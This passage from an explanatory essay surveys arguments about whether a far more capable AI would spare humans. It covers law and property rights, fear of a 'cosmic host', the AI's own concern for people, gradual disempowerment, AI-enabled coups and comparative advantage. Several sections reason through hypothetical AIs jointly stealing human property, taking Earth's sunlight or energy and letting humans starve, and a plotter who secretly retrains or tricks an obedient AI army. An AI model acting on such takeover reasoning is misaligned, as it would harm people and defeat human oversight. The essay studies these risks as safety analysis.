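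Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, as the economist Ronald Coase proposed for harms of this kind. But an AI that wanted nothing from people would have no use for the payment, and one that did want something could take it without agreeing to stop.

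### Would AIs need a law that protected humans?

People who no longer had anything useful to sell might still be safe if they owned property and AIs respected it. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to keep theft under control, but not to share their values or want their skills. Hanson suggests that robots might respect human property if they relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, and he thinks people could then live comfortably on their savings.

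*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how such a law might survive without kindness. Law works roughly as an agreement among a very large group to side with anyone a smaller group tries to dominate. To break it, plotters would have to secretly recruit people who together hold most of the power, and each person they approached would have reason to report them. If they succeeded, they would also set a precedent, and some of them might be the next victims. The essay accepts that none of this restrains an agent more powerful than everyone else combined.

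Assadi develops the argument furthest in *The case for AI property rights*. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. His example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take that wealth, and Alaska could not stop them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing.

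Fear of being the next victim can strongly deter theft when the current victims own little. Suppose an AI owns 100 and would gain 5 by joining a theft of everything humans own. It would do better to refuse if joining added more than about a 5% chance of later losing everything itself. If its share of the theft were 100, it would accept an added risk of up to 50%. On this reasoning, humans would be safer owning a small part of a very rich economy than owning most of it.

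Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* and objected that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. AIs could agree to exclude only those who produced nothing, which would leave productive AIs with little to fear. Assadi replied that each AI would eventually become obsolete too, while still owning its savings. A rule against useless owners would therefore threaten every AI that expected better ones to follow.

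This reply depends on AIs expecting to fall behind. Filan suggested that designers might make AIs easy to upgrade, so that older ones could keep up. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan thought that might be harder because nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded.

They also discussed a world in which the best AIs did 60% of the work and would never become obsolete, while weaker ones did the other 40%. Assadi thought robbing humans might frighten the weaker AIs into striking or demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

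### Could AIs agree to leave humans out?

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's. A person who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn doesn't get a reputation as a thief. The page also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. Nobody could predict when the human residents would change those laws, but it would be surprising if they never did.

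AIs might also be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build another AI to represent their interests. They would then have less need to judge one another by how they treated humans. Assadi doubts these methods would solve all their problems. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a weakness in the jointly built AI from less capable parties.

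The hen example shows that a property system can exclude a weaker group, but hens have never owned anything under human law. People already own land and shares, and AIs might acquire theirs from people under the same rules. Cancelling human ownership could then raise doubts about property the AIs had bought. The AIs might avoid this by declaring all past purchases valid and barring only humans from ownership from then on.

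*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why a clear dividing line between AIs and humans would make it easier for AIs to steal from humans. If everyone already expected AIs to side with AIs, they could act together without a risky conspiracy. If no equally obvious division remained among them afterwards, each could regard the theft as a special case and worry less about being next. American law protected property for generations while treating enslaved people as property, so a legal system can exclude a clearly marked group and still work for everyone else.

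The essay therefore recommends against separate laws for humans and AIs, and suggests people would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations. Assadi similarly thinks gradual progress would help, because many kinds of AI would come to depend on the existing property system. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI rapidly overtakes everyone, or if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights.

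### Fear of stronger powers

An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth might still worry about meeting something stronger. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced alien civilisations, a god, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He suggests that these beings may have norms, and that a new superintelligence would have selfish as well as moral reasons to follow them.

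Bostrom suggests that even if the host couldn't reach Earth, it could influence an AI here by predicting the AI's behavior and adjusting its own actions in places the AI cared about. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what the host wanted. If the reasons for obeying were selfish, Bostrom would expect the AI to obey even without moral motives.

Even a remote possibility of punishment might give the AI a reason to spare humanity, because it could be giving up very little by doing so. On Yudkowsky's figures, Earth blocks about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If that light were all the AI gave up, it would do better to spare Earth as long as it thought taking the light added more than a one in two billion chance of losing everything.

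But the host's norms might not protect humans. Bostrom mentions that influence over these norms could depend on power or computing capacity, and that the host might prefer a misaligned AI if most of its members were misaligned AIs with the same goal. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his proposal rests on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and advanced AIs would want and how similarly they would think.

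As with Vanderschraaf's rule, a bad reputation among ordinary AIs would deter a dominant AI only if they could harm it or withhold something it needed. They would also have to object to how it had treated humans. The same conditions apply to the cosmic host. Tiny probabilities of punishment can support opposite conclusions, since some powerful being might punish an AI for *wasting* sunlight on humans. The AI would need a reason to think that punishment for harming humans was more likely.

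## The view that only the AI's values could protect the weaker side

If nobody can punish a dominant AI and it gains nothing by trading, it will spare people only if it wants to. It might care about them, or it might refuse to take what belongs to others even when it would benefit from doing so. Hume's remarks on creatures that cannot resist and Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight both lead to this conclusion.

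### Adding concern to the calculation

The earlier condition for peace counted only what the strong side gains and loses. Suppose it also treats each unit of the weak side's welfare as worth k units of its own. At k = 0 it doesn't care about the weak side at all, and at k = 1 it cares about both sides equally. If an attack would cost the weak side L, the strong side keeps the peace when

**g / (1 − w) + kL ≥ pV − K.**

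Like the original condition, this one is only an illustration. For the dominant attacker described earlier, peace was worth 300 and an attack 980. Suppose the weak side would lose 7,000 in an attack, far more than the prize of 1,000, because people would lose their lives as well as their property. The attacker holds back if k is at least 680/7,000, or about 0.097. If victory were certain and involved no losses for the attacker, the required k would rise only to 700/7,000, or 0.1. Greater power removes the fear of punishment, but it makes little difference to an attacker that already cares enough.

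Greater patience also makes no difference when the stronger side is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting. If the prize is worth 10 a round to the stronger side, trade is worth 3, and the weaker side loses 70, then the stronger side gains 7 a round by taking the prize instead of trading. The weight it must place on the weaker side's loss, k, is therefore 7/70 = 0.1, however patient it is (whatever the value of w).

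This level of concern protects people only partly. An AI with k = 0.1 would not start the war, but it would take a unit of wealth whenever the owner lost less than ten units of welfare as a result. People might survive with very little property, which would be peace through submission. To prevent a theft that cost the victim exactly what the thief gained, k would have to be 1.

A rule against taking things works differently. Suppose an AI disliked breaking the rule enough to count each theft, large or small, as a loss of 700. However little it cared about people's welfare, it would leave the weak side alone even if victory were certain, and it wouldn't take a single unit of wealth.

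Both versions assume that the AI understands welfare or property as people do. They also put human welfare and the AI's goals on a common scale, which nobody knows how to do in practice.

### How little concern would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange with Soares that an AI might spare humanity even if it cared about people only very slightly. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on whatever weak agents exist. An AI could be much less kind than that and still spare humanity, because it would have so much to spend.

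By Yudkowsky's figures, Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that gave people a billionth could leave Earth's sunlight alone and have more than half of that share left. A trillionth would cover only about 0.2% of Earth's sunlight, though that is still hundreds of times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. Christiano sees no need for people to die if an AI gives them a billionth, but he thinks an AI that gave them a trillionth might only store records of their brains.

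But setting aside a share of resources for people differs from giving their welfare a weight k. An AI that had set aside a billionth of its resources for people would use that share for them even if it had better uses for the energy. If it instead gave human welfare a weight of one billionth, it would spare Earth's sunlight only if people's loss was at least a billion times its own gain from taking the light. Christiano accepts that an AI with some concern for people might still kill them if sparing them significantly hindered its other goals.

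Christiano's main evidence that an AI might have some concern for weaker creatures is that humans, the only minds of this kind we have observed, care about them a little. He adds that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that evolution or training would hardly select against kindness that took almost no resources. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for appearing kind.

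Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that training would not repeat, such as people's need to trade favours before they were clever enough to keep track of them. Christiano replies that if many separate accidents made humans kinder, other processes probably have helpful accidents too. He takes more seriously the objection that training could eliminate an AI's kindness, because developers keep training it as it becomes more capable, whereas evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent. He thinks that would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

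A single species is weak evidence for any precise probability, but it is still a reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern for people. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because of fighting and rapid industrialisation. Even on his view, slight concern would protect people poorly.

### Would people welcome the AI's concern?

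Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources might give people a good future if the AI used it in exactly the right way. He doubts the AI would, because there are many ways to care about someone's preferences. An AI might grant wishes literally, so that only the people who worded their wishes most carefully survived. It might have trouble deciding what a baby wants, including whether the baby wants to grow up. It might also prefer to spend those resources on something similar to humans that it liked better.

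He doubts that humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. If people met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship instead of simply fulfilling their desires.

Christiano replies that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates their help usually try something else. They can respect its independence without a complete theory of what it would want after long reflection. Soares worries that people might approve of each change an AI made and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. The exchange shifted Soares's view a little, and he conceded that the argument plausibly supported at least a one in a thousand chance that an unfriendly AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

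The Bit Universe gives Soares's objection only limited support, because the agent that rearranged the human region ignored what its inhabitants wanted. An AI that gave any weight to people's stated wishes would have a clear reason not to kill them. The objection therefore gives more reason to worry that people could lose control of their future than to expect extermination.

### What gentleness requires

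The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this kind of concern in his 2024 essay series on "otherness and control". In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he contrasts niceness with the attitude of an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. He points out that a goal people admire could be just as dangerous. An all-powerful utilitarian trying to maximize pleasure might break down human bodies and use the matter to produce pleasure more efficiently.

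For Carlsmith, being nice means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. A nice agent treats others with respect, doesn't kill or enslave them, and helps them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

Carlsmith also defends respect for boundaries. He imagines a law-abiding group that fills its houses and gardens with boxes of paperclips. The neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society allows it because the property belongs to the group. An AI that respected boundaries could let people run their own lives without first working out what was best for them, which partly answers Soares. It would still have to decide what belonged to whom. Carlsmith admits that this is difficult, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory. It is at least as hard to say whether people have a right to the sunlight that falls on Earth.

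Carlsmith asks what human niceness consists of and how people should treat agents with different values, including AIs. He does not predict here that AIs will be nice.

In *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*, Carlsmith compares two men who sought contact with animals. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, visited an octopus every day until she was used to him, then moved his hand slightly towards her and let her reach out and touch it. Timothy Treadwell lived among grizzly bears in Alaska for thirteen summers and refused to carry bear spray or put up an electric fence. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend.

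Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, even though they did not return the feeling. But gentleness also requires seeing the other creature as it is, including the danger it poses. Foster was stronger than the octopus and had little to fear from her, and a dominant AI would be in the same position towards people. People would be closer to Treadwell's position, and their gentleness would not protect them.

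### Could anyone be trusted with total power?

If everyone else's only protection is the strong party's values, those values have to be very good. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether any human could meet the standard that Yudkowsky sets for an AI with total control of the future.

The worry comes from a version of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. Two sets of values may lead to the same actions in ordinary life but completely different ones when pursued to their limits. For example, a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and one who wants only to minimise suffering would both give money to a hospital today. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with happiness, while the second might end all life.

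If small differences in values are always disastrous at this scale of power, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a paperclip-making AI. Carlsmith takes this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that you could trust only yourself with total power, and perhaps only yourself at this moment, since reading a book might change your values slightly.

Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he expects that many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But he thinks we should be wary of judging agents by how much we would like the universe if they controlled all of it. People already live with others whose values differ from theirs, partly because no one person has total power. He sees AI risk largely as a more intense form of the familiar problem of balancing power between agents with different values. Giving an AI better values would reduce the danger but would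 not remove the reasons for limiting its power.

### Can one agent be cooperative by itself?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) question whether cooperation can be a property of a single agent. They call AI *solipsistic* if its design treats the world as fixed and other agents as part of the environment, rather than as players who will respond. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Cooperation in this sense cannot be one agent's skill, because an equilibrium depends on what everyone does.

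Their opening example is set on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI booking systems make reservations that nobody will use, to be sure of getting tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, restaurants that were fully booked have empty tables and hundreds of people have been unable to eat out, although every system has done its job perfectly.

Good values in each AI may not be enough when there are many AIs. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also object to relying on one well-aligned AI, because if its values were slightly wrong, no other system could check it.

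They argue that solipsistic AI tends to undermine itself, because the harder it exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change that behaviour. They mathematically separate the direct effect of a new strategy, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, from the effect of everyone else's response. With invented numbers, if a more aggressive strategy directly gains an AI 10 points but the responses take away 15, the AI ends up 5 points worse off.

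This result assumes that the responses harm the AI. If nobody else can affect the AI, the responses do it no harm and the aggressive strategy gains the full 10. Such an AI could treat everyone else as part of the environment without making a mistake. The paper does not cover this case, but its definition implies that cooperation would have no role, since only one player's choices would matter. How the AI treated people would depend entirely on its goals.

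Trivedi and colleagues' second argument, about legitimacy, is that people who have no say in an arrangement resist it or withdraw, and coordination breaks down. But as with Vanderschraaf's rule, the risk of this restrains an AI only if people can harm it or withhold something it needs. Otherwise, the AI would have to value their consent in itself to be restrained.

### Infants, disabled people and farm animals

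Humans already have power over beings who cannot fight back or bargain, such as infants. Parental love protects most infants, but humans evolved a special attachment to their own children. An AI would have no such history. Parents also live among other adults, who can take a child away from a cruel home.

Many societies spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, including some who will never be able to work. This is closer to what people would need from an AI, because much of the help comes from strangers. But disabled people have relatives who vote, and anyone may become disabled later. Their protection has also failed, as when Nazi Germany murdered many thousands of disabled people living in institutions. The care of infants and disabled people shows that concern for the powerless exists, but not how reliable it would be in a carer whom nobody could hold to account.

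Farm animals are a harsher test, because they cannot vote or sue, and few humans expect to become one. Most people would prefer animals not to suffer, and many countries ban some forms of cruelty. Yet farms kill billions of animals a year and keep many of them in close confinement because it makes meat cheaper. In the model's terms, k is above zero but too low to stop this. Survival is a poor guide to the animals' welfare, since cattle and chickens are numerous because people use them.

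Christiano draws a more hopeful lesson from how people treat cows. He says people kill cows to get something they want, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. If a meat substitute were just as good and cost no more, people's existing concern for cows might be enough to end most slaughter. An AI with similarly weak concern for humans might spare them if it gained almost nothing from taking their land and energy, but not if it valued those resources as much as people now value cheap meat.

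## The view that cooperation among humans would fail first

An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still end cooperation among people. Rulers and employers bargain with other people largely because they need their help. Workers produce the goods, taxpayers fund the state, and soldiers and police defend it. AI that could do all of this would remove that need even if it weren't strong enough to defeat humanity, so cooperation between the powerful and everyone else might break down well before any AI became dominant.

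*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state's dependence on its citizens explains much of what it does for them. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and a motivated army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

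Citizens have power over a ruler because they provide work and taxes and because they could rebel. A ruler who no longer needed their taxes might still fear a revolt, and a ruler with robot police might still need engineers. The worst case for citizens is an AI that lets the ruler do without their work and taxes and also put down any revolt.

### Drift, neglect and seizure

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody plans the outcome. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments automate administration and defence to keep up with other countries. Workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century. As machines take over their work, they receive a smaller share, and the economy responds less to what ordinary people want to buy.

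Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have less and less say in how society develops. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Politicians lose control too, since they rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. All of humanity could end up powerless even if every AI followed its instructions.

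Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect a human elite to stay in charge, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else. They compare AI to oil, which takes a lot of capital to exploit, is usually controlled by a few owners, and brings in money whether or not the population is educated or healthy. A government that lived on AI income would gain little by building schools. Companies would have no reason to pay people they didn't need. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a shift from the rich-country pattern towards the Saudi one as a warning sign.

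A coup would be faster and deliberate. Anyone who seizes a government today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and any of them may refuse or raise the alarm. If a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of betraying it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%. An army of obedient machines would also contain nobody to win over, unlike Hume's alliance of men against women.

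These dangers call for different remedies. A court might stop a coup, but it would have no grounds to stop a company from replacing its staff. Writers also disagree about how likely the dangers are. Drago and Laine describe neglect as the default result of AI that replaces human labour. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a *tail risk*, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Carvalho also thinks that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

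### The vote as a concession

If political rights depend on what citizens can do to their rulers, history should show rulers granting those rights under pressure. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. They did this even though the new voters would use the vote to tax them.

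The model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In some years the poor can revolt, and in others a revolt would gain them nothing. A revolt always succeeds when they can mount one, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. The elite can prevent a revolt by taxing itself and sharing the money, but the poor know it has no reason to go on paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more reliable because it lets the majority set taxes every year.

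Some invented numbers show when the elite has to give way. Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax would add another 10. (Above that rate, the rich would move their wealth into activities that the state cannot tax.) After a revolt, each poor person would have 14 a year. Let q be the chance that the poor can revolt in any given year, and let w be 0.9, so that next year's income counts for 90% of this year's. If the elite pays the full 10 only in years when a revolt is possible, then from the start of such a year its payments leave a poor person as well off as a steady income of

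**10 + 10 × [1 − w(1 − q)].**

| Chance of a threat each year (q) | Value of temporary payments | Value of revolt | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 14 | 20 |

When q is below one third, temporary payments cannot prevent a revolt, so the elite extends the vote. When q is higher, the poor can expect another chance to revolt soon, so the elite can keep power by paying them whenever they threaten to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before full democracy.

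If q falls to zero, the elite gives the poor nothing. AI surveillance and automated police could have that effect in a country without democracy. The effect on an existing democracy is less clear, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can never take the vote back. They justify this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. AI might make it easier. If the elite could cancel the vote as soon as the danger passed, the vote would be worth no more to the poor than temporary payments.

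### Did fear of revolt bring democracy?

Britain's Reform Acts fit the model fairly well. Riots broke out repeatedly before the first, in 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Act raised the electorate to only 813,000, leaving about 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s, the House of Commons rejected further reform as unnecessary. After an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, it passed the Act of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and inequality fell.

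Acemoglu and Robinson accept that causes other than fear probably contributed. Elites may have come to believe in wider rights, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform. These causes are hard to separate from fear in individual cases, since unrest and new ideas often spread together.

Two later studies test the theory more directly. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how seriously European governments had to take the threat of revolution at home. They compare these events with voting reforms between 1820 and 1938 and find strong support for the theory. A revolution in a neighbouring country is a useful measure because domestic politics is less likely to have caused it, although it could also spread democratic ideas across the border.

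Aidt and Franck compare unrest across constituencies and find a more complicated pattern in the 1832 reform. Violence affected the 1831 election, which was essential to the reform's later success. But when members of Parliament voted on the bill, they responded to orderly demonstrations, meetings and petitions, not to violence. A large peaceful crowd may still remind politicians that it could turn violent. Even so, the finding suggests that people gained influence by organising and persuading as well as by frightening their rulers.

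### What oil money does to governments

Oil states are a modern test of what happens when a government can get money without relying on its people. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because they live on income from a resource as a landlord lives on rent. In the mid-1980s, theorists began to explain how such income could keep autocrats in power. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, reward loyal supporters, and avoid the demands for representation that often accompany taxes.

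Haber and Menaldo challenged the idea that resource income weakens democracy in 2011, using data going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself over time, so that permanent differences between countries, such as geography, could not distort the results. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources. It tended to increase in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A regression covering 163 countries linked more oil income to slightly more democracy.

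Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion for recent decades. One of their two main criticisms is that Haber and Menaldo compared resource-rich countries only with their own pasts. Many of those countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had become much more democratic over the same period, so oil may still have held back democracy.

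Their other criticism is about timing. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

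From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate as countries without it. After 1980, the countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 per person as oil producers, the others became democratic five times as often.

The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that when a country's oil income rises by $2,618 per person, a typical difference between countries in the data, its score on a 100-point scale of democracy falls by about one point over five years if the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They calculate that even after 1984, oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores.

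Andersen and Ross make the stronger case about recent decades, because two centuries of data can easily hide an effect that began in the 1970s. They believe it began because autocrats gained control of the oil money, which helped them survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but they say they cannot prove this without better data on when each country took over its oil industry. If they are right, who receives the income from a resource matters more than how much of it the country produces, and the same might be true of AI.

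Even Andersen and Ross point to other studies in which oil made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no effect, on average, on countries that were already democratic. By the time Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It now has a public investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet their citizens live very different lives, so reliance on resource income does not determine how a government will treat people.

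*The Intelligence Curse* also compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

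This explanation supports Acemoglu and Robinson more than it supports the idea that revenue alone determines policy, but it is not very reassuring about AI. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the fear is gone, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. Oil states still depend on human soldiers and officials, so the evidence from them may understate what rulers could do with AI. This is an inference, since no state has yet replaced all of these people.

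### Would people let it happen?

Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving while people lose their influence. The 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two such accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies this assumption in both. The assumption needs a defence because, in the early stages, most people would still have jobs and votes, which they could use to slow the technology down. Companies that replaced their workers would also lose customers if those workers could no longer afford to buy anything.

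Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies would use some of their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. The argument is strongest if each step benefits most voters at the time and becomes harmful only later, when they have less power to reverse it.

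### Teaching AI to refuse

Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Someone plotting a coup would then once again need the consent of those carrying it out. But the earlier calculation relied on 1,000 people making separate decisions, and 1,000 copies of one AI would probably all decide the same way. Someone who secretly retrained the model, or found a way to trick it, could win over the whole army at once. Armed forces could restore some of the protection by using several independently built models, as long as no single person could alter them all.

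Refusal would also do much less to prevent neglect. A government can close schools and cut pensions without breaking the law, and one that controls the legislature can change the law before it gives an order. An AI that refused every harmful order, lawful or not, would be deciding policy itself, and citizens would depend on its judgement.

### Spreading ownership

People who lost their jobs could live on a share of what AI produced, and that share might not need to be large. If workers now receive 60% of national income and output grew tenfold, 6% of the new total would match their current earnings at today's prices. Drago and Laine argue that a country that made these payments could fall behind its rivals, but a cost of 6% would matter only if the rivalry were close.

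The greater difficulty is ensuring that the payments continue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on governments for money, reversing the present relationship. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would avoid an annual decision about payments, but the state would still have to protect the shares.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's example of the English aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning wealth doesn't guarantee influence when newer kinds of wealth grow faster. But this is relative disempowerment, and people could lose a good deal of influence without becoming poor. Norway's experience suggests that timing matters more. Its citizens already controlled their government when the oil money arrived, so a country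 that wanted to share AI wealth would do best to settle the terms while people could still withhold their labor.

### AI for the many

Cheap AI might also give ordinary people more power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest *AI delegates*, systems that would represent a person's interests and keep up with decisions too fast or complex for people to follow. A delegate could explain a proposed law, monitor how officials spent money, or help thousands of people organise a boycott. However, a company could restrict or switch off any delegate that ran on its computers. A government with much more computing power could use its own systems to detect the boycott before it began.

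In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, both effects work through q, the chance that people can threaten their rulers. If AI helped citizens organise well enough to raise q from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of temporary payments would rise from 11.9 to 15.5. Rulers could then prevent a revolt without giving up power, but they would have to keep paying. If surveillance cut q to zero, citizens would have no way to make an autocrat pay, however capable their own AI was.

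## Whether humans would still have anything to trade

Salib and Goldstein's AI keeps the peace in order to trade with people, and Thompson's spares them for their output. Both reasons apply only if people have something to offer. Economists' standard reason for thinking they would is the law of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo. The law depends on *opportunity cost*, what a party gives up by doing one job instead of another, so even the less productive side may have something to sell.

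### A trade between unequal producers

An online post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example with two goods and the energy, in joules, that each side needs to make them:

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **AI** | 5 | 20 |

The AI needs far less energy than a person to make either a hamburger or a video. But it could make four hamburgers with the 20 joules it uses to make a video, while a person who makes a video gives up only one hamburger. Both sides therefore gain if a video trades for between one and four hamburgers. At a price of two, the person uses 10,000 joules to make a video and gets hamburgers that would have taken them 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

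The arithmetic is correct, but it protects people only under four conditions:

1. Neither side can take what the other has. The AI saves 10 joules by buying a video, but with the 10,000 joules the person used, it could make 500 videos. If a failed theft cost it only the trade, it would try at any odds better than one in a thousand.
2. Neither side can replace the other with something better. If the AI could build a machine that made videos for 8 joules, it would stop paying 10.
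3. Dealing with each other costs little. If explaining the order and checking the video took the AI more than 10 joules, it would make its own.
4. Both sides can live on what they earn. Suppose the person has 30,000 joules a day and needs seven hamburgers to survive. Working alone, the person makes three. Trade raises that to six, and the person still starves.

### If computing power is scarce

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes the best-known case that human work could stay valuable. Suppose some amount of computing power lets an AI do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor could do $200 worth of medicine in the same appointment. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but using it for medicine instead of engineering loses $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human does the medicine,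 together they produce $2,200.

This works because people don't need computer chips to think. Many of Smith's critics reply that chips would become so cheap that the AI could do both jobs. Smith answers that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it as a doctor keeps rising.

Salib and Goldstein apply the argument to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It might be better than people at maintaining its own computers, but steering repair robots would take computing power that it could otherwise use to find primes. It could instead hire people to do the repairs and give them something that takes it little computing power to produce, such as a vaccine formula. They set two conditions for this kind of trade to last, however capable the AI becomes. The AI must be short of something that human workers use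 little of, and it must always have a valuable use for a little more of it. This AI meets the second condition because there are infinitely many primes to find.

Salib and Goldstein also give reasons why people might stay better than AI at some jobs for a while. Robots may remain clumsier than human hands, and AI developers may struggle to get training data for some tasks. An AI trained on human writing might even prefer that humans do certain things. They don't expect these advantages to last forever. Trade in land and materials wouldn't be enough either, because it would end once people had sold what they owned.

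*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that low pay may not make up for poor work. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate, and a worker who wastes expensive materials is not cheap to employ. An AI might also finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. These objections would rule out some jobs, but not those where mistakes do little harm and the instructions rarely change.

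### If energy is scarce

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for an AI that is short of energy, because people need energy too. Such an AI would do better to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

An example with invented figures shows how the answer changes. Suppose a robot needs 10 hours of chip time and 10 kilowatt-hours of energy to do a day's maintenance work. A person needs no chips but uses 40 kilowatt-hours a day, including the energy for food, heating and transport.

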